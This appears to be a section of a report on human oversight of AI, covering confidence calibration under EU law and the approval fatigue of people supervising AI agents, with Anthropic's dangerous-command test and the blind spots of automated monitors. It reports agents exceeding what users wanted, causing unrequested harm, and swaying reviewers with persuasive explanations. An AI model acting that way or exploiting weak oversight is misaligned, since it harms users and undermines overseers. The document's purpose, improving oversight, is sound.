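After their visual-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had replaced the student's whenever the AI's first choice was well ahead of its second. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. However, when the AI was wrong, the final answer would have been right 31.2% of the time, down from 37.5%. The whole gain would have come from right AI answers that students had rejected, so deferring to the AI would have reduced under-reliance but made over-reliance slightly worse.

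Under deferral, the decisions the system makes with high confidence could also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Withholding avoids this problem, provided that overseers really consider the high-confidence recommendations too.

The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for handing the case to a person. It gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the income they declared. Such a rule can catch a doubtful case even when the model's confidence is high.

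### Accuracy information under Articles 13 and 15

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply some of the information needed to check a confidence display. Under Article 15, a system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure this. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people. Where applicable, they must also help deployers interpret the output.

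Neither article mentions calibration or requires a confidence score for each output. A provider can truthfully declare a system's accuracy and still display misleading scores. In the example with 200 outputs, the system is right 67.5% of the time, but its average stated confidence is 75%. A deployer could detect this gap by comparing the average score on its screens with the declared accuracy, without re-examining any cases. The ECE is at least as large as the gap, which here is 7.5 percentage points. But the check assumes that the deployer's cases resemble those in the provider's tests, and it misses overconfidence in some outputs that is offset by underconfidence in others.

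Calibration errors can also cancel out between groups of people. For example, a system might give 90% confidence to 100 outputs about younger applicants, 95 of them right, and to 100 about older applicants, 85 of them right. The overall expected calibration error is zero, yet the system makes three times as many errors about older applicants at the same stated confidence. A provider that reports accuracy by group should therefore report calibration by group too.

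Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. For a system with a confidence display, a deployer would have to track at least:

- how many outputs fall into each range of confidence, since a sudden shift may mean that the population has changed;
- the share of outputs in each range that turn out to be right, overall and for relevant groups;
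- how often overseers accept wrong outputs in each range;
- all of these figures again after the provider updates the model.

For the second and third items, someone has to re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where confidence is low, which is a good way to find individual errors. But the sample also needs enough high-confidence cases, because overseers and deferral rules are most likely to let those through.

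Small changes in a confidence score's accuracy are hard to detect. If outputs marked 90% are now right only 85% of the time, a sample of 100 with 85 right gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77–91%, which still includes 90%. A sample of 400 with 85% right narrows the interval to about 81–88%, which excludes it. A small office may need a year to collect that many cases, and the population could change again in the meantime. Until the provider recalibrates a score that has become unreliable, the deployer could hide the score or suspend any rule that lets confident outputs through without review.

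## Repeated approval requests from AI agents

The overseers in the previous sections mostly checked one output at a time, such as a diagnosis or a score. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending emails. Many agents ask a person for approval before some of these steps.

This makes errors harder to see, because a harmful result can come from steps that each look harmless. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder and, twenty requests later, to share that folder with a supplier. An overseer who has forgotten that the folder contains the list has little reason to refuse the later request.

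The number of requests also affects how carefully people can review each one. Answering 200 requests a day takes about 33 minutes at ten seconds each, and 6 hours 40 minutes at two minutes each. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command, but often not enough to find out what it would do. People who use an agent to save time are unlikely to spend most of the day supervising it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

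### What users approve

Anthropic has published several figures on users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The table shows those from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests to carry out a single step that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start with approval requests switched off | 25% |
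| Users who have ever switched requests off or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% |

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

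Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

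The 97% approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether users reject the right requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they can see where a task is heading. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

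### The test with a dangerous command

To measure how often people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

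The researchers gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check. Combining the two would have raised the rate only to 89.6%. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

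Testers also detected the dangerous command less often later in a session, with the rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked through requests quickly may account for part of the fall.

The study is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but the exact rate it found may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this study.

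In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

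### Why overseers may get worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes beyond tiredness. Their position paper claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.
2. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than the user can properly review them.
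3. Because the agent seldom needs help, the user becomes passive and loses track of what it is doing.
4. With less practice at the underlying task, the user also becomes less able to recognise mistakes.
5. If developers then treat the user's approvals as a sign of good work and train the agent on them, they may reward outputs that are easy to approve rather than correct.

Older research on automation and studies of other AI tools give some support to the third and fourth steps, but there is less evidence about agents themselves. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a study of software developers cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts, but not that using agents made them worse at oversight.

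Other evidence is less directly related to the claim, such as a study cited by Mitchell and colleagues that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fifth step is a hypothesis that they describe as a potential feedback loop. Anthropic's test also doesn't establish a lasting decline, since it measured detection within single sessions.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. Anthropic's users do change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, though nobody has shown whether they catch more harmful actions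 as a result.

### Fewer and better requests

The simplest response is for the agent to ask less often. Anthropic's auto mode divides actions into three levels. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within the project, because the user can review and undo those changes. Most other actions go to an automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

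A check that filters requests before they reach a person could make human review much more manageable. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. If the check flags 89% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the others, a person would review about 49 requests, nine of them dangerous. At two minutes each, this would take about 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 333 hours. Dangerous requests would also no longer be rare among those reviewed, which should make them easier to notice. But one dangerous request would go through unseen, and the two rates come from different tests, so real results could be worse.

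An automated check can be barred from approving some actions. The check in Anthropic's system is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so the user has to run such an action personally or leave auto mode. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value. Both measures keep a person involved, but neither document tests how carefully people review the requests.

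Mitchell and colleagues also propose batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of related actions and the user then reviews all the changes together. This would help with the customer list, provided the review came before the agent shared the folder. Batch review suits work the user can undo, but it comes too late for a payment or an email.

Requests could also describe a command's consequences instead of showing only the command. "Delete 400 customer records, with no backup" is easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic's tests support this indirectly. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the automated check, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The same information might help people, but these tests did not involve human reviewers.

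Such a description should come from the actual command and the files it would affect, rather than from the agent alone, because people may be swayed by an agent's persuasive explanations. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the automated check for a similar reason, so that they can't lead it to allow a dangerous action. Including the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the check worse at catching unwanted behaviour.

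### Limits on the reviewer's workload

Software alone can't give reviewers enough time. If an employer wants two minutes of attention per request and gives each reviewer an hour a day, a reviewer can handle 30 requests a day. For 200 requests a day, the employer would need seven reviewers or an agent that asks less often.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. The lower detection rate after 50 requests is a reason to try a limit, but Anthropic did not test whether a break would restore attention. Without realistic limits, reviewers may find their own ways to cope. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

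Another proposal is to have requests reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from approving them. A developer who needs the agent's work by five o'clock has a reason to click "approve", however well trained they are. A colleague without that deadline can be stricter, but needs time to learn what the task is about.

Employers could use planted errors to find out whether these measures work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss an error could be given a break, rotated or retrained. Anthropic's method shows that planting errors can be fairly safe, because only the text on the screen has to change. In live work, the software would then have to reveal the test and show the real request, as airport screening software does with fictional weapons.

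Other ideas in the paper's inventory are new and untested. One is to track whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as the user gets tired. The paper also acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. If an employer rewards longer review times, reviewers may leave requests open longer.

### Overall accountability in finance

Financial officials have begun to question whether people can review individual AI outputs. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability. On this view, a bank should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which it uses generative AI, as it would for a process without AI. Another version of the article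 names IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Financial Stability Board.

Jakubowski (2026) reported in February, in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, that firms had raised similar concerns with the Bank. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary.

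The officials appear willing to keep individual approval. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report lists it as one of several forms of oversight, suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. For highly autonomous agents, the report also describes a "human-in-command", who sets limits on the agent and manages its overall impact. It recommends that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything, and allows AI to do much of the monitoring as long as people remain accountable. The final version, published in October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

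Holding senior staff accountable overall gives them a reason to invest in better controls, and they can change things that a reviewer can't, such as the agent's permissions or the number of reviewers. But this accountability doesn't stop a wrong payment as it happens, and its legal basis may be incomplete. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that the UK's existing rules on senior managers' responsibility in finance do not fully address AI tools that make decisions autonomously.

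### The case for individual approval

The best reason to keep some individual approvals is that some actions can't be undone. There may be few enough of these to review properly. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need about three minutes in total. The estimate relies on an AI model's classification of individual actions, and the share of irreversible actions would probably be much higher for a bank's payment agent.

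Users also know what they meant, which an automated check has to infer. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have meant that the agent could overwrite the project's history, and asking the user is the quickest way to find out.

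Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, and says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of those systems. The testers did poorly at routine approval in long sessions, but someone who receives two well-explained requests a day may do much better. Most proposals for graded requests assume this, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### When Article 14 would apply to an agent

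Article 14 of the AI Act covers an agent only if it is a high-risk system or part of one. It would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not an ordinary coding agent.

Article 14 does not fit AI agents well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of human oversight assume a person receives a classifier's output. Under Article 14, overseers should similarly be able to interpret, disregard or reverse an output. Once an agent has sent an email and the recipient has read it, the overseer has no output left to disregard. Oversight of such actions can be effective only if the overseer can intervene beforehand.

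Article 14 does not require a person to approve every step, apart from its separate rule on verifying biometric matches. If users click through hundreds of requests, the provider would struggle to argue that this is effective oversight, even if the log contains an approval for every action. Supervising the task as a whole fits the article better, provided the overseer can follow what the agent is doing and stop it in time, which for irreversible actions still means approving each one.

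Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer restrictions, but its evidence does show that routine approval can be a weak safeguard. The evidence doesn't show that watching agents and interrupting them works well, because Anthropic has not published a detection rate for users who supervise this way.

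Supervising the whole task can also conflict with data protection law. Suppose a hiring agent reads 500 applications and asks a manager for permission to send 450 rejections. The manager checks the agent's plan, looks at a few examples and approves the request. This might be reasonable supervision of the agent, but under the UK regulator's draft guidance, the rejections the manager did not look at would count as solely automated.
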